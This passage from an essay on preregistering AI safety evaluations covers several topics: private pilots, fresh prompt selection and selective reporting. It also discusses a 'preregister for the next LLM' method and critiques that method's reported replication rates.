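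A team can also revise a registered plan. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on 6 March 2026 and revised it on 20 April after improving their method, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. A team that finds a new kind of attack during testing should test it at once and label the result exploratory, since the plan only limits which tests the team may call planned.

Preregistration has drawbacks. A team may have to report an analysis that it later recognises as poor, and amending the plan takes time when a deadline is close. With or without a plan, if the developer retrains the model late in testing, the evaluator has to repeat the main run on the final version or state that the results describe an earlier one.

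Vaccaro argues that registration still matters when experiments are cheap, because low cost makes it easy to search for good results without disclosing the search. This answers another objection, which Vaccaro attributes to the economist John Horton and colleagues, that registration is pointless when anyone can cheaply rerun an experiment. Even if a published test gives the same answer when rerun, readers still don't know how many other tests the team tried first.

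### Private pilots

An ordinary registration does not stop a team from running everything in private, finding a favourable battery and then registering a plan to test it. Vaccaro's template calls for the full history of pilots. A dishonest team can still leave some out, but only by making a specific false statement that a former employee or the provider's usage logs could expose.

A private pilot does more harm if the main run reuses its prompts. At temperature zero, the models will mostly repeat their answers, so the team will have registered a result it already knows. If the prompts are fresh and the models are equally safe, the pilot gives the team no advantage, because a single registered test still has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. The plan should therefore require prompts that neither model has answered before. The team could draw them from a large pool using a random number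 that becomes public only after registration, such as a lottery result.

Even with fresh prompts, a team could use the pilot to find a battery on which its model really is better and report only that one. The result would be true but one-sided. The team can limit this problem by reporting a fixed core of batteries for every release, since a missing battery would be obvious.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard for studies that use language models as instruments. Researchers may experiment freely on current models, but they must register the final procedure and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune the procedure to a model that isn't available yet. Frequent releases make this method easier to use. Across the releases studied, the wait from a random day to the next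 release averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3.

They tested it on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 ways of prompting them. When a prompt produced a false effect on one model, the next model did not show it in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In their registered test, the effect did not appear in six of seven cases.

These rates are less impressive than they look. On the second task, a false effect meant that a model chose one of two answers at least 53 times in 100. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such effects would disappear on a second try by chance, close to the observed 73%. The protection may come mostly from measuring again on something new, such as fresh prompts. On both tasks, more than a quarter of the false effects carried over.

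The method suits outside evaluators who want to know whether a test battery or grader works on models in general. It is weaker for a developer testing its own products, because the developer can run the next model privately long before its release. In that case, an outside tester who keeps the prompts secret until the main run better protects against a private pilot.
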